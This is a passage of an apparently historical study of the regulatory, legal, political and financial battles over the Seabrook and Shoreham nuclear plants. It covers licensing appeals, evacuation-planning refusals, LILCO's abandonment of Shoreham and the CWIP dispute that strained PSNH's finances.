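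The EPA's regional office gave PSNH preliminary approval on condition that the company move the intake from 3,000 to 7,000 feet offshore. Both the company and environmental groups appealed. PSNH began building in July 1976, before the appeals were decided, and in November the regional administrator, John McGlennon, rejected the design. President Ford read about the decision in The Wall Street Journal and asked for the story behind it (Connor 1976, *Nuclear Plant in New Hampshire*). The newspaper reported that PSNH stood to lose about $300 million if it stopped building, and that if it continued, it would spend about $15 million a month on a plant that might never run. An EPA spokesman said that the company had started at its own peril.

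The NRC's Appeal Board suspended the permits, and work stopped in January 1977. The Carter administration took office that month, and its EPA head, Douglas Costle, consulted a panel of agency staff and overruled McGlennon. The NRC then restored the permits. The league went to court and in February 1978 won the ruling summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978). The court sent the decision back to Costle because he had relied on information from outside the hearing record, which the league had not had a chance to test by cross-examination. The judges did not decide whether the tunnel would harm the clams. *Vermont Yankee*, which followed seven weeks later, would probably not have changed the result, since a statute already entitled the league to this kind of hearing.

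With the EPA's approval in doubt again, the NRC voted 2 to 1 to halt construction from 21 July 1978 until the EPA decided. About 2,200 workers hurried to finish what they could. In Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga*, a Clamshell spokesman called the order "the beginning of the end of nuclear power in this country". Another, in The Harvard Crimson's *Court Order Halts Seabrook Construction*, called it a "limited victory" and pointed out that work on delayed plants had often resumed. Work at Seabrook resumed after about three weeks, once Costle had approved the tunnel a second time. The court upheld that approval in May 1979, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979) reports. Later that month, the court let the NRC stop investigating three alternative sites.

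The NRC had ordered the halt within a week of the alliance's rally of 20,000 people. But Time judged that neither the demonstrators nor Governor Thomson had influenced the stops and starts at Seabrook, and the February court ruling is enough to explain the order. Backus remembers the alliance's support warmly, including a human chain around the courthouse during the hearings. This support raised the lawyers' spirits, but they had won the ruling before the chain formed.

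Meanwhile, PSNH was strengthening its case by building. By July 1978 the plant's owners had spent $400 million. According to Time, their theory was that the plant would become harder to stop as it grew. The NRC's method of comparing sites rewarded this, because it counted only the money still needed to finish the plant. If a plant would cost $2.3 billion at either of two sites, and the company had already spent $400 million at one, the NRC would count only $1.9 billion for that site. The appeals court admitted that it was troubled by a method that encouraged companies to build early, but it did not forbid the method.

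### What a delay cost

The money already spent on a plant made it harder to refuse a licence, but it also made delay more expensive. A utility that had borrowed and spent $1 billion at 12 per cent owed $120 million in interest for the first year of delay. If it borrowed that sum too, it would owe about $134 million for the second year, and the project would cost about a quarter more with no change to the plant. Interveners could therefore do a company serious financial harm even if they eventually lost the case. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) put the cost of delay at up to half a million dollars a day, or about $180 million a year, when interest rates were between 15 and 20 per cent.

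Some months of hearings cost less than this. A hearing that did not delay construction cost the company little more than its legal fees. A delay early in a project also cost less interest, because the company had spent less by then. At Seabrook, three weeks' interest at 12 per cent on $400 million would have come to less than $3 million, although the owners also had to deal with idle workers and contractors. If the state commission agreed, a utility could add the interest to the price of the plant and recover it from customers later.

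### The refusal at Byron

Outright refusals were very rare. Backus writes that the NRC had never rejected a construction permit or operating licence for a nuclear plant. That was true of its final decisions at the time, but in January 1984 one of its licensing boards refused an operating licence to the Byron station in northern Illinois.

The Rockford League of Women Voters and another group, DAARE/SAFE, had intervened against Commonwealth Edison, the owner of the Byron plant. According to a summary drafted by NRC staff (1984), the board heard evidence on eight disputed issues in the spring and summer of 1983, and the company won on seven. It lost on quality assurance, the checks a company uses to confirm that its contractors have built a plant correctly, because the board found that it had not met its burden of proof. The company had to show that it could rely on the contractors' work, so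 the interveners did not have to prove that Byron was dangerous.

Commonwealth Edison appealed, and the NRC's Appeal Board sent the case back to the licensing board, which heard more evidence and authorised the licence on 16 October. The Rockford League of Women Voters and DAARE/SAFE contested that decision in their *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*. On 31 October the NRC allowed the company to load fuel and run the first reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power.

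The interveners had held up approval for nine months and made the company defend its workmanship a second time. If the reactor had been ready to run in January, with $1 billion of debt at 12 per cent, the delay would have cost about $90 million in interest. If it was still under construction, the delay would have cost much less. But the refusal also gave the company a chance to supply the missing evidence, and once it did, the board no longer had a reason to withhold the licence. According to Utility Dive, the NRC first upheld a refusal for a commercial reactor in 2013, in the case of a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs whose would-be builder was wholly owned by a French company.

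### Who caused the delays

Over about a decade, the time needed to plan, license and construct an American reactor had risen from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979). The Carter administration proposed a bill in 1978 to speed up licensing. *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*, a paper on the bill from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, put the total time at 12 to 15 years and attributed the overwhelming majority of it to regulation. It cited critics who accused interveners of deliberate stalling, and noted that Canada could build a reactor in six years.

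Utilities gave a different account when the Federal Power Commission surveyed them about late power stations from 1967 onward. They cited supplier problems 154 times, labour problems 142 times and regulation 51 times. A category combining legal challenges with bad weather and other causes came up 34 times. The Environmental Law Reporter argued that attempts to restrict interveners had failed partly because they did not address construction problems, supply shortages or the bureaucracy's own slowness.

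These counts record how often utilities named a cause, not how many months of delay it led to, so a few bitterly contested plants could still have lost a great deal of time. Cohen (1979) analysed licensing cases since 1966 statistically and found that certain kinds of intervention led to major licensing delays, which raised a plant's cost by up to 10 per cent. The length of the delay depended on the issues in dispute. But interveners could not force major changes in a plant's design. Seabrook's longer intake tunnel fits that finding, since it changed the plant but not the reactors.

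Cohen's 10 per cent was the top of the range, and even that may overstate the interveners' effect. They had good reason to pick plants with poor sites or unresolved safety problems, which the regulator might have examined slowly anyway. But the regulator might also not have pursued its own doubts if nobody had objected, so it is hard to assign each month of delay to one party.

Seabrook had the same difficulty. The league asked for the EPA hearing and later won the court ruling that put the approval in doubt. The EPA approved the cooling system, withdrew its approval and then restored it through a faulty procedure. PSNH chose to build before the question was settled. If any one of these had not happened, construction would probably not have stopped in July 1978. Roisman and a spokesman for the nuclear industry both blamed the regulators, and Time quoted an analysis in which the NRC's own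 staff described "a system strangling itself in red tape".

As the first reactor neared completion in the 1980s, the league and its allies turned to emergency planning. They argued that no plan could protect the crowds on the beach in a serious accident. Massachusetts, whose border lay just to the south, joined them, and as a state it could also refuse to help carry out an evacuation plan.

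## Local refusal to plan an evacuation: Shoreham

Suffolk County, on Long Island, had already shown how much trouble a county or state could cause by refusing to take part in the emergency planning that a reactor needed for its licence. Neither the county nor New York State had the legal power to forbid the Shoreham reactor, because only the federal government could decide whether a reactor was safe enough to run. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules relied on local police to direct traffic in an evacuation and on local officials to tell people when to leave. The county could withhold that help from the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which owned Shoreham.

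LILCO and its allies argued in court that federal law overrode the refusal. A federal appeals court disagreed in March 1987, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987), because the county had not prevented LILCO from applying for a licence. The refusal was therefore lawful partly because it left the NRC free to license the plant without the county.

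### How the county turned against the plant

LILCO announced in April 1965 that it would build a nuclear station for $65 million to $75 million. It later enlarged the design, and by the time it received a construction permit in 1973, it expected to pay $560 million. LILCO put the final cost at $5.6 billion, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). About $2 billion of this went to borrowing costs. The company blamed most of the increase on federal safety requirements that became stricter during construction.

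The first organised opponents, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, cross-examined LILCO's witnesses at the construction hearings, according to a court ruling in Roberts's White House file, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986). Suffolk County then supported the company. In a brief to the licensing board, LILCO (1983) recalled that the county executive, H. Lee Dennison, had urged the board in 1970 to "grant immediate licensing".

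On 3 June 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, about 15,000 people rallied at Shoreham, and the police arrested some 600 who had climbed the fence. As at Seabrook, the arrests did not stop construction. The accident hurt LILCO's prospects more than the protest did, because it led to changes in the licensing rules.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, a reactor could get an operating licence without a plan for evacuating the surrounding area. Under a rule the NRC issued in August 1980, it would license a reactor only if it found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. A company had to submit plans for protecting people within about ten miles of the reactor and food supplies within about fifty. The NRC wrote the detailed standards on the assumption that the company and local governments would cooperate.

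The law also left a way around local governments that refused to plan. Congress had let the NRC rely on a "State, local, or utility plan" if it gave reasonable assurance of public safety. Under the NRC's rule, a company that failed some of the standards could argue that the gaps did not matter at its plant or that it had made up for them. But the rule did not explain how the NRC would judge a plan that a company had written alone, according to the court opinion in *Massachusetts v. United States* (1989), published in the Environmental Law Reporter.

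Suffolk County at first agreed to help. In 1981 it signed a contract to write the new plan, for which LILCO would pay $245,000. In February 1982 it decided to return the first $150,000, saying the money created an apparent conflict of interest, and it hired its own experts for about $600,000. They modelled how radiation would spread and how traffic would move. They also asked school bus drivers and volunteer firefighters whether they would report for duty in an accident or go to their families first.

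The county legislature held eight days of hearings in January 1983 and sent members to Three Mile Island to talk to local officials. On 17 February it concluded that evacuating residents could take between 14 and 30 hours. Suffolk County (1983) set out the reasons in a motion to the licensing board. Long Island is long and narrow, with few suitable roads. People living east of the plant would have to drive past it to escape, possibly through the radioactive cloud. Many others would leave without being told to, blocking the roads. The legislature thought that an evacuation lasting more than ten hours would trap people in their cars and expose them to high doses of radiation. It also thought that staying indoors would not protect them well enough. It resolved that no plan could keep residents safe and that the county would not adopt one. The county then asked the board to end the case, since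 LILCO could no longer meet the rules.

LILCO replied that the county had cooperated for 12 years and then suddenly changed its mind. The county's consultants had never said that planning was impossible, and the company accused the legislators of having decided before the hearings began to reject any plan. It quoted one legislator who had asked whether the reactor used high-octane or regular fuel. LILCO argued that if a county could block a licence by declining to plan, it could also close a reactor that was already running, and might reverse itself after the next election.

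The company had a motive to belittle the legislators, but it had identified a weakness in the county's legal case. The county wanted the board to stop without hearing evidence on whether LILCO could protect people by itself, so its motion did not depend on whether the estimate of 14 to 30 hours was right. The county's best answer was that a plan it did not believe in would mislead residents into thinking they were safe. The board went ahead with hearings on LILCO's own plan.

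### An electric company directs the traffic

Governor Mario Cuomo appointed a committee to study Shoreham and, after reviewing its results, announced that the state would not adopt a plan either. LILCO now had to plan for an evacuation without either government's help. Its four-volume plan relied on an organisation of more than 1,300 people, most of them LILCO employees. They would sound 89 sirens, broadcast instructions and post 193 traffic guides at 147 places. They would also make a stretch of two-way road one-way and park company vehicles across traffic lanes to steer drivers onto the evacuation routes. The evacuation might cover 160 square miles and send more than 100,000 people to reception centres.

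The state, the county and the town of Southampton sued, arguing that a private company had no right to do these things. LILCO answered that a company could do whatever the law did not forbid, and that its guides would not use force. In February 1985 a state trial judge ruled against LILCO. He held that declaring an emergency, closing roads and managing an evacuation were powers of government, and that New York had never given them to an electric company. He also doubted that drivers would have much choice with LILCO's vehicles parked across the Long Island Expressway.

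The ruling made the governments' refusal to help much more effective, because a court had now found that LILCO could not lawfully supply a substitute. The company fell back on an argument it called realism. It said that state and county officials would respond to an accident whatever they had said beforehand, and that their involvement would remove the legal difficulty. Suffolk County and the State of New York (1984) called this fantasy. They argued that any help would be unplanned and that the rules demanded assurance before the reactor opened.

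### The White House and the drill

The NRC also required a test of the plan, with officials playing their parts in a simulated accident. It scheduled one for 13 February 1986 and arranged for federal employees to stand in for the missing state and county officials. The county responded by making it a crime to play such a role without the legislature's approval.

The Justice Department drafted a letter asking the county not to prosecute federal employees, but first it had to ask the White House about a promise President Reagan had made. In October 1984, less than a month before the presidential election, Reagan had assured William Carney, a Long Island congressman, that his administration did not favour imposing federal authority over local objections to "the adequacy of an emergency evacuation plan".

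In a memo of 22 January 1986, Roberts advised that the promise should not stop the letter, or a lawsuit if the county would not back down. He reasoned that the county was resisting any plan and any test of one, which was different from making specific objections that Washington then overrode. He also thought Reagan had not given up the federal government's constitutional right to prevail over local law. The distinction was legally neat, but under it the promise would have done very little for Carney's constituents, whose county objected to all evacuation planning. Federal officials held the test that year without the county.

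### The NRC changes the rule

Later in 1986, the NRC accepted much of LILCO's realism argument. It reasoned that in a serious accident, state and county officials would have a duty to help and would turn to the company's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". In February 1987, it proposed adding this reasoning to its rules. Cuomo and Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, who had refused to plan for Seabrook, were among about 20 elected officials who protested at a hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Acts to Bypass Local Veto of A-Plants*. Opponents also sought help from Congress, but the House voted 261 to 160 against an amendment that would have kept the old requirements for the two plants, as the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1987) records. The NRC adopted the rule 5 to 0 in October.

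Under the new rule, the NRC assumed that officials would do their best to protect the public. If a company could not meet the planning standards because a government had refused to take part, the NRC could also presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan. A government could rebut this second presumption, for example by offering an adequate plan of its own in good faith. Producing a better plan was the most obvious way for opponents to show that they would not use LILCO's, but doing so would have removed the obstacle to the licence.

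Massachusetts and New York, along with the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and other groups, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Boston, which upheld it in September 1988. The court thought common sense supported the NRC's prediction, since officials who opposed a reactor would still prefer a plan to improvisation in an accident. It also noted that the rule allowed other ways of rebutting the presumption, and it left the states free to challenge how the NRC applied the rule to a particular plant.

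That November, after the presidential election, Reagan signed an order letting the federal government draw up evacuation plans where local officials would not. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Acts to Curb States’ Ability to Block A-Plants* accused him of betraying states' rights and of waiting until the order could no longer hurt Republican candidates.

In April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power. It was the first American reactor licensed on the basis of a company's own emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The county had lost a six-year argument over whether a reactor could open without its help, but LILCO had already agreed never to run the plant.

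### Why LILCO gave up a licensed reactor

A federal licence allowed LILCO to run Shoreham, but New York's Public Service Commission decided how much of the plant's cost customers would pay. In December 1985 the commission found that managers' mistakes had added $1.4 billion to that cost and barred LILCO from charging customers for that amount. Shareholders bore the loss and also went without dividends for five years.

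LILCO was losing public support as well. In September 1985 Hurricane Gloria cut off power across Long Island, and customers were angry at how slowly the company restored it. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986. In a late 1985 poll, 77 per cent of Suffolk residents opposed opening the plant, as did 71 per cent of Long Islanders in a June 1988 poll.

In July 1986 the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could buy LILCO, with or without its consent, and close Shoreham. The authority offered $8.75 a share in March 1988, then $10 and $12, and the company's directors rejected each offer. In May, still facing a takeover, LILCO agreed to give up Shoreham for $1 in return for 5 per cent price rises in each of the next three years. "We have gotten everything we wanted," Cuomo said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before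 Opening*.

Parts of the deal needed the legislature's approval, which Cuomo could not get. The federal judge who later handled the county's lawsuit explained in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Co* (Weinstein, 1989) that legislators in both Albany and Suffolk wanted the plant closed but did not want the blame for higher electricity prices.

The county had brought that lawsuit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which is aimed at organised crime and allows triple damages. It accused LILCO of lying to the commission to win price rises while the company was building Shoreham. After a two-month trial, the jury found for the county on some of its claims. Weinstein then dismissed the case because he thought the act did not apply to a dispute over electricity prices. He also saw other legal obstacles and gaps in the proof.

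LILCO still faced an appeal and a separate claim on behalf of more than a million past and present customers. If the verdict had stood and the customers had received damages on the same basis, the company would have owed more than $4 billion, and a second trial might have raised that to about $10 billion. The shareholders' stake was worth less than $4 billion. On 14 February 1989 LILCO settled for about $400 million, to be paid over a decade, mostly as refunds and lower bills. The commission's staff had calculated that this was the most LILCO could pay and still recover. Because the payments were spread over so many years, they were worth only a little over $200 million at the time. Weinstein approved the settlement as a good bargain for customers whose legal case was weak.

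Two days later the commission granted LILCO a temporary price rise on condition that it did not operate Shoreham. Weinstein expected the company to keep applying for a licence, and perhaps to challenge the condition in court, but only to preserve its negotiating position. If it operated the plant, it would lose the price rise and go bankrupt. On 28 February LILCO signed a new agreement with Cuomo to close Shoreham. "Shoreham is dead," Weinstein wrote on 14 April, a few days before the NRC licensed the plant. LILCO's shareholders approved the agreement in June, and New York's highest court later upheld it.

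The state therefore closed the reactor mainly through its power over electricity prices, which the Supreme Court had left to the states in the California case. Many people at Weinstein's hearings feared a nuclear accident, but LILCO gave up the plant for financial reasons.

The refusal to plan had still done much to bring the company to that point. The failure of the plant's backup diesel generators in a 1983 test also caused delay, but the reactor was ready for low-power tests by the summer of 1985 and then waited almost four years for a full licence. During that time LILCO paid interest on a plant that earned nothing. Weinstein cited an estimate that the indirect costs of the dispute, including keeping the plant ready, came to as much as $1 million a day. The delay also gave the state time to create the power authority and the county time to bring its lawsuit. If the NRC had licensed Shoreham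 in 1985, the state would have had to close a working reactor, which would have been much harder.

LILCO also made its own position worse by running the low-power tests in August 1985. It ran them because it expected a full licence and thought waiting would cost more. The tests left the reactor radioactive, so the state could not close it without an expensive clean-up.

### Who paid for Shoreham

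Shoreham never sold any electricity, which was what most of its opponents wanted. The opponents had also wanted LILCO's shareholders to pay for the plant, but customers paid most of the cost. The settlement let LILCO recover $4.2 billion from customers over 40 years. The company also charged them for closing, dismantling and holding the property, which had cost $965 million by the mid-1990s.

LILCO's prices rose by 5.4 per cent in February 1989 and by 4 to 5 per cent in each of the next five Decembers, which compounds to about 31 per cent. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32 per cent of the average bill. The average household paid $424 for it that year and the average business $3,735, according to the New York State Comptroller. LILCO's electricity cost 18 cents per kilowatt-hour that summer, the highest price in the country and almost double the national average of 9.3 cents.

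But these figures overstate what the refusal itself cost. If Shoreham had opened, customers would still have had to pay for most of its construction, because the commission had disallowed only $1.4 billion. The refusal added the costs of the clean-up, replacement power and interest during the delay. Some testimony before Weinstein suggested that prices might be lower with the plant closed, so it is hard to say how much better off customers would have been with a working reactor.

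Shareholders absorbed the $1.4 billion and, by LILCO's estimate, lost another $1 billion in dividends. They also bore the $400 million legal settlement, which the company could not recover through its prices. A tax deduction of more than $780 million on the disallowed costs reduced their losses, and would have saved LILCO about $265 million at a tax rate of 34 per cent.

Some shareholders did worse than others. Weinstein noted that many of the original owners were people of modest means saving for retirement, while speculators who had bought their shares cheaply stood to gain most from the company's recovery. The state authority's offers, which rose from an initial $8.75 a share in March 1988 to $21.50 in October 1994, give some idea of that gain.

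By January 1989 the fight with LILCO had also cost Suffolk County's taxpayers more than $35 million. The company had probably spent about as much, some of which it passed on to customers. A speaker at one of Weinstein's hearings complained that residents were in effect suing themselves and paying the lawyers on both sides.

The Long Island Power Authority took over LILCO in 1998. Newsday reported that the authority would issue about $7.6 billion in bonds for the purchase and refinance about $3.2 billion of LILCO's earlier debt, most of it from Shoreham. The authority expected to finish paying for the takeover by the end of 2026, 37 years after LILCO agreed to close the reactor.

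### The same refusal at Seabrook

The ten-mile zone around Seabrook reached into Massachusetts, and Dukakis refused to plan for that part of it. He argued, as Cuomo did, that nobody could guarantee a safe evacuation. Like LILCO, the plant's owners responded with their own plan for the Massachusetts towns. Some teachers near the plant also said they would not take part in an evacuation, but Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987) noted that the new rule could override their objections.

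After a full exercise of Seabrook's emergency plan in June 1988, Massachusetts, several towns and local groups contested both the plan and the results. The NRC rejected their main objections and licensed the plant for full power in 1990. Massachusetts had wanted to show how much radiation people might receive in particular accidents, but the NRC refused to hear this evidence because its rules called for testing a plan against general standards rather than particular accidents. A federal appeals court upheld the full-power licence in January 1991, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991). The court held that the law required "adequate protection", which allowed for some risk.

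Both plants faced a refusal to plan an evacuation, benefited from the same rule change and received licences. Long Island's geography may have made the case against Shoreham more persuasive to the public, but it did not prevent the licence. The differences between the two states' powers mattered more.

Shoreham was in New York, and LILCO sold its electricity there, so Cuomo's government could refuse to plan an evacuation, threaten to buy the company and influence the terms on which LILCO recovered its money. New Hampshire regulated PSNH, and its government supported Seabrook and planned for an evacuation on its own side of the border. Massachusetts could not take over a utility in another state. It also could not set PSNH's prices, so it could not offer the company a price rise to abandon the reactor or withhold one if it refused.

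Ownership also mattered. LILCO owned all of Shoreham, so the state could settle the reactor's future with one company. PSNH shared Seabrook with other utilities, so a deal with PSNH alone would not have closed it. PSNH's bankruptcy in 1988 did not end the project, and other owners still wanted to run the reactor.

Two plants are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed, and public opinion may have differed too. In the 1978 survey near Seabrook, opposition was about half as common as it later was to Shoreham, although that survey came before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But public opposition would have needed officials with the power to act on it. Once the NRC stopped requiring Massachusetts's help with an evacuation, Dukakis controlled little else that Seabrook's builder needed.

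## Ratepayers, lenders and the bankruptcy of Seabrook's builder

PSNH was too small to pay for Seabrook out of its own earnings. It could keep building only while regulators, lenders and partner companies supplied the money, and its opponents tried to persuade them to stop.

Opponents who put financial pressure on a utility try to cut off the money for a project or make it more expensive to raise. This differs from a consumer boycott, in which customers stop buying, and from shareholder activism, in which shareholders use their votes to change a company's policy. A boycott was impractical for PSNH's customers because the company was a monopoly. The campaigners in New England mostly went instead to the state legislature, the utility commission and the towns considering buying part of the plant.

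### Who pays the interest on an unfinished plant

The dispute over construction work in progress (CWIP) was about whether customers should pay the interest on a plant during construction or, under the traditional rule, only after the plant opened.

Suppose a company builds a plant by spending $250 million at the end of each of eight years, all of it borrowed at 12 per cent. In the second year it owes $30 million in interest. If customers pay the interest each year, it rises by $30 million a year and reaches $210 million in the eighth year. By then they have paid $840 million, and the plant enters the books at $2 billion.

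If customers do not pay, the company has to borrow the first $30 million too, and it then owes interest on that. After eight years the recorded cost, in millions of dollars, is:

*250 × (1.12⁸ − 1) ÷ 0.12 ≈ 3,075*

The extra $1,075 million is the same $840 million in interest plus $235 million in interest on interest. In the eighth year, the company has to borrow $303 million to pay interest, more than it spends on construction.

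| | Customers pay during construction | Customers pay after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments before opening | $840 million | None |
| Company's debt at opening | $2,000 million | $3,075 million |
| First year's charge for the plant, with a 12 per cent return and 30-year depreciation | $307 million | $472 million |

Charging early is not necessarily worse for customers. If they had kept the $840 million and earned 12 per cent on it, they would have had exactly $1,075 million by the time the plant opened. A household with savings in a low-interest account would gain by paying early, while one with high-interest debts would lose. The more important difference is who bears the risk. If the company abandons the plant in the eighth year, customers who paid in advance have lost $840 million. If they had not paid in advance, investors would bear the loss, unless a commission later made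 customers pay for the abandoned plant.

Under the traditional rule, a utility can also record an "allowance for funds used during construction", which counts as income although nobody has paid it. A company with a large unfinished plant can therefore report healthy earnings while running out of cash.

### The 1978 election

In April 1977, PSNH asked New Hampshire's commission for higher rates, including a charge for construction work in progress (CWIP). The commission held 22 days of hearings and in May 1978 allowed the company to collect another $30 million a year. Of the $479 million rate base, $111 million was unfinished construction, mainly at Seabrook, according to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Legislative Utility Consumers' Council v. Public Service Company of New Hampshire* (1979).

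At the hearings the company's treasurer, R. J. Harrison, testified that lenders wanted to see cash and would stop lending once the allowance made up too much of the company's profit. E. W. Meyer, an investment banker, said PSNH's cash earnings already fell short of its interest and dividends. Dennis Logue, a Dartmouth professor testifying for a state council that represented customers, disagreed. He said PSNH had recently sold new shares without difficulty, and he expected investors to accept the allowance because he thought the company would finish the plant. Harrison and Meyer had a reason to make PSNH look weak, since they supported its request for money, but the commission's expert agreed with them.

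The legislature passed a bill to ban the charge, but Governor Thomson vetoed it. In the 1978 election his Democratic opponent, Hugh Gallen, campaigned against the charge, and his supporters' bumper stickers read "Whip CWIP". Gallen won and signed a ban that took effect on 7 May 1979. Batchelder (1988), writing for the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *In re Public Service Co*, explains that the commission had by then included CWIP in PSNH's rate base for less than a year. The company had built without the charge before May 1978.

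The Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes’ Achilles Heel* says public anger over CWIP drove Thomson from office. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservative Thomson tries New Hampshire comeback*, written during the 1980 campaign, attributed his defeat to the issue only "in part". The National Governors Association's biography of Gallen instead attributes the defeat to a split in the Republican vote, after Wesley Powell, a former Republican governor, lost the party's primary to Thomson and ran as an independent.

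The split vote alone is a weak explanation for Thomson's defeat. Gallen received 133,133 votes, Thomson 122,464 and Powell 12,349, according to the New Hampshire Manual's *General Election, 1978*. Even if all of Powell's voters had still voted, Thomson would have needed about 93 per cent of them to beat Gallen. This does not prove that CWIP decided the election, because voters may have had other reasons to reject Thomson. But the charge was prominent in the campaign, and the legislature had already voted against it.

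The voters who elected Gallen were rejecting advance payment for Seabrook rather than the plant itself. In 1979 he called out the National Guard to protect the site from demonstrators, and he later supported a plan to raise public money for the plant. The campaign against CWIP could win a statewide majority partly because it was also open to people who wanted the reactor.

### A cash shortage

Irvin Bupp, an energy consultant who had used Seabrook as a teaching case at Harvard Business School, gives approximate figures for PSNH's 1980 cash flow in *Seabrook: A Case Study in Mismanagement* (1985). The company reported a profit of $60 million, but this included $72 million of the construction allowance. After removing the allowance and adding back depreciation, which also involves no cash, Bupp found that the company had taken in only $5 million. It paid $48 million in dividends and spent $233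 million on construction. It raised $200 million from outside investors and covered the remaining $76 million by running down its working capital.

The CWIP ban contributed a good deal to this shortfall. According to the figures in Batchelder's opinion, PSNH had put about $409 million into the first reactor by the end of 1980. A 12 per cent return on that sum would have brought in about $49 million a year before tax, nearly two-thirds of the shortfall. But PSNH could have saved almost exactly as much by suspending its dividends. It kept paying them, presumably because it needed to sell more shares, and by 1982 was paying $75 million a year.

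In 1980 the commission allowed PSNH a higher rate of return because the ban had shifted more of the risk to its shareholders. Lenders and shareholders could see that risk when they decided whether to put in more money.

### Selling parts of the plant

In March 1979 PSNH, which owned half of Seabrook, announced that it wanted to sell much of its stake. The Massachusetts Municipal Wholesale Electric Company, a consortium of 31 small public power companies, offered to buy another 14 per cent of the plant. Local voters had some control over these companies but none over PSNH. According to the Clamshell Alliance, veterans of its protests who lived in the affected towns campaigned in town meetings and before electric light boards, and blocked more than half of the purchase.

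The numbers fit that claim. In October the consortium told PSNH that it could buy at most 6 per cent of the plant, leaving 8 per cent unsold. The plant's estimated cost was then $2.6 billion, so the unsold share represented about $210 million. But Bupp attributes the buyers' loss of interest to the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened in the same month as PSNH's announcement, and does not mention the town campaigns. The two explanations are compatible, since the accident gave voters a strong reason to refuse and public ownership allowed them to do so.

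PSNH had other trouble finding buyers. Its largest partner, United Illuminating of Connecticut, was also trying to sell half of its 20 per cent share. New Hampshire's commission barred PSNH from selling to the state's wholesale utilities and told it to keep at least 28 per cent of the project. PSNH ended up with about 36 per cent. By then the project's cost had risen so much that this share was far more expensive than the half PSNH had started with.

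### The protest on Wall Street

Some campaigners confronted lenders and investors directly. In September 1979, according to the Clamshell Alliance's photographic archive, the group's supporters occupied the Boston headquarters of First National Bank, which invested in nuclear power. A much larger action followed in New York on 29 October, the fiftieth anniversary of the 1929 stock market crash.

More than 4,000 people tried to close the New York Stock Exchange by blocking its approaches, demanding that it delist 61 companies involved in nuclear power. McKibben and Tyson (1979), in *Police Arrest 1002 Anti-Nuke Protesters At Wall St. Rally*, reported that the exchange had told its employees to come in two hours early and paid them overtime. Many of those who arrived later stepped over the protesters. Trading began at ten as usual. Volume was lower than normal, which an exchange spokesman called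 a coincidence. The share price of General Electric, one of the targets, ended the day unchanged. Two people arrested that day later put the number of arrests at 1,045 in Truthout's *Occupy Wall Street, 1979*.

McKibben (1979), in *New York Takes Stock Of Anti-Nuclear Protest*, judged that the protesters had "failed tactically", but many organisers called the day a success because of the publicity. One brokerage employee told reporters that the protesters were probably right but that he thought people would take ten years to realise it. Another broker said people with money would simply phone in their orders from elsewhere.

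Even a day without trading would have done little to Seabrook. Investors on the exchange mostly buy shares from one another, so the companies do not receive the money. PSNH raised cash by selling new shares and bonds and by borrowing from banks. On 28 December, two months after the protest, it issued a preliminary prospectus (in the NRC's files) for another $30 million of bonds. To hurt PSNH, protesters would have had to persuade investors to refuse those bonds or demand more interest.

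### What moved the lenders

The testimony in the CWIP case suggests that lenders cared mainly about cash. In July 1979 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission telephoned Bob Burke, a senior vice-president at the credit-rating agency Moody's, to ask about the utilities that owned Three Mile Island. The commission's *Record of Telephone Conversation* (1979) notes that Moody's did a full review whenever a company raised new money. Burke said that, apart from an accident, no single factor would have led Moody's to lower the rating of Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant.

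Investors reacted to the Three Mile Island accident. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, describe a dramatic effect on the share price of the plant's parent company and on utility shares generally. But Linke and Zumwalt (1980), in *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, found that nuclear utilities' betas were similar before and after the accident. A share's beta measures how strongly it tends to rise and fall with the whole market. It would not show a sudden drop in price or a greater risk that one company would go bankrupt. The finding therefore does not show that lenders ignored the danger to a company like PSNH.

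PSNH's securities had been rated a solid A in 1972. On 15 January 1982 its bonds and preferred shares fell below investment grade, the minimum rating many large investors will accept. The only other utilities rated that low were the owner of Three Mile Island and United Illuminating. Three days before the downgrade, New Hampshire's commission had given PSNH six months to cut its stake in Seabrook to 28 per cent and threatened to cancel the second reactor if the company missed the deadline.

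The commission could make such threats because PSNH needed its approval to issue new securities. That spring it let the company sell three million shares and $60 million of bonds, on the condition that it spend none of the money on new commitments to the second reactor, according to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Public Service Co* (1982). This directly restricted how PSNH could use new financing, which the Wall Street protest had not done. In December, however, the court overturned the commission's attempt to stop work on the reactor, and PSNH continued at a slower pace.

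### One vote and a three-month halt

By the Clamshell Alliance's account, the campaign won its narrowest victory in 1981. PSNH wanted the state to authorise $500 million in bonds, which electricity customers would repay. Gallen supported the measure and the state Senate passed it, but the House rejected it by 168 votes to 167. The tally comes from the campaign, and Bupp's otherwise detailed history does not mention the measure. The $500 million was two and a half times what PSNH had raised from outside investors in 1980, so losing it would have been a serious blow.

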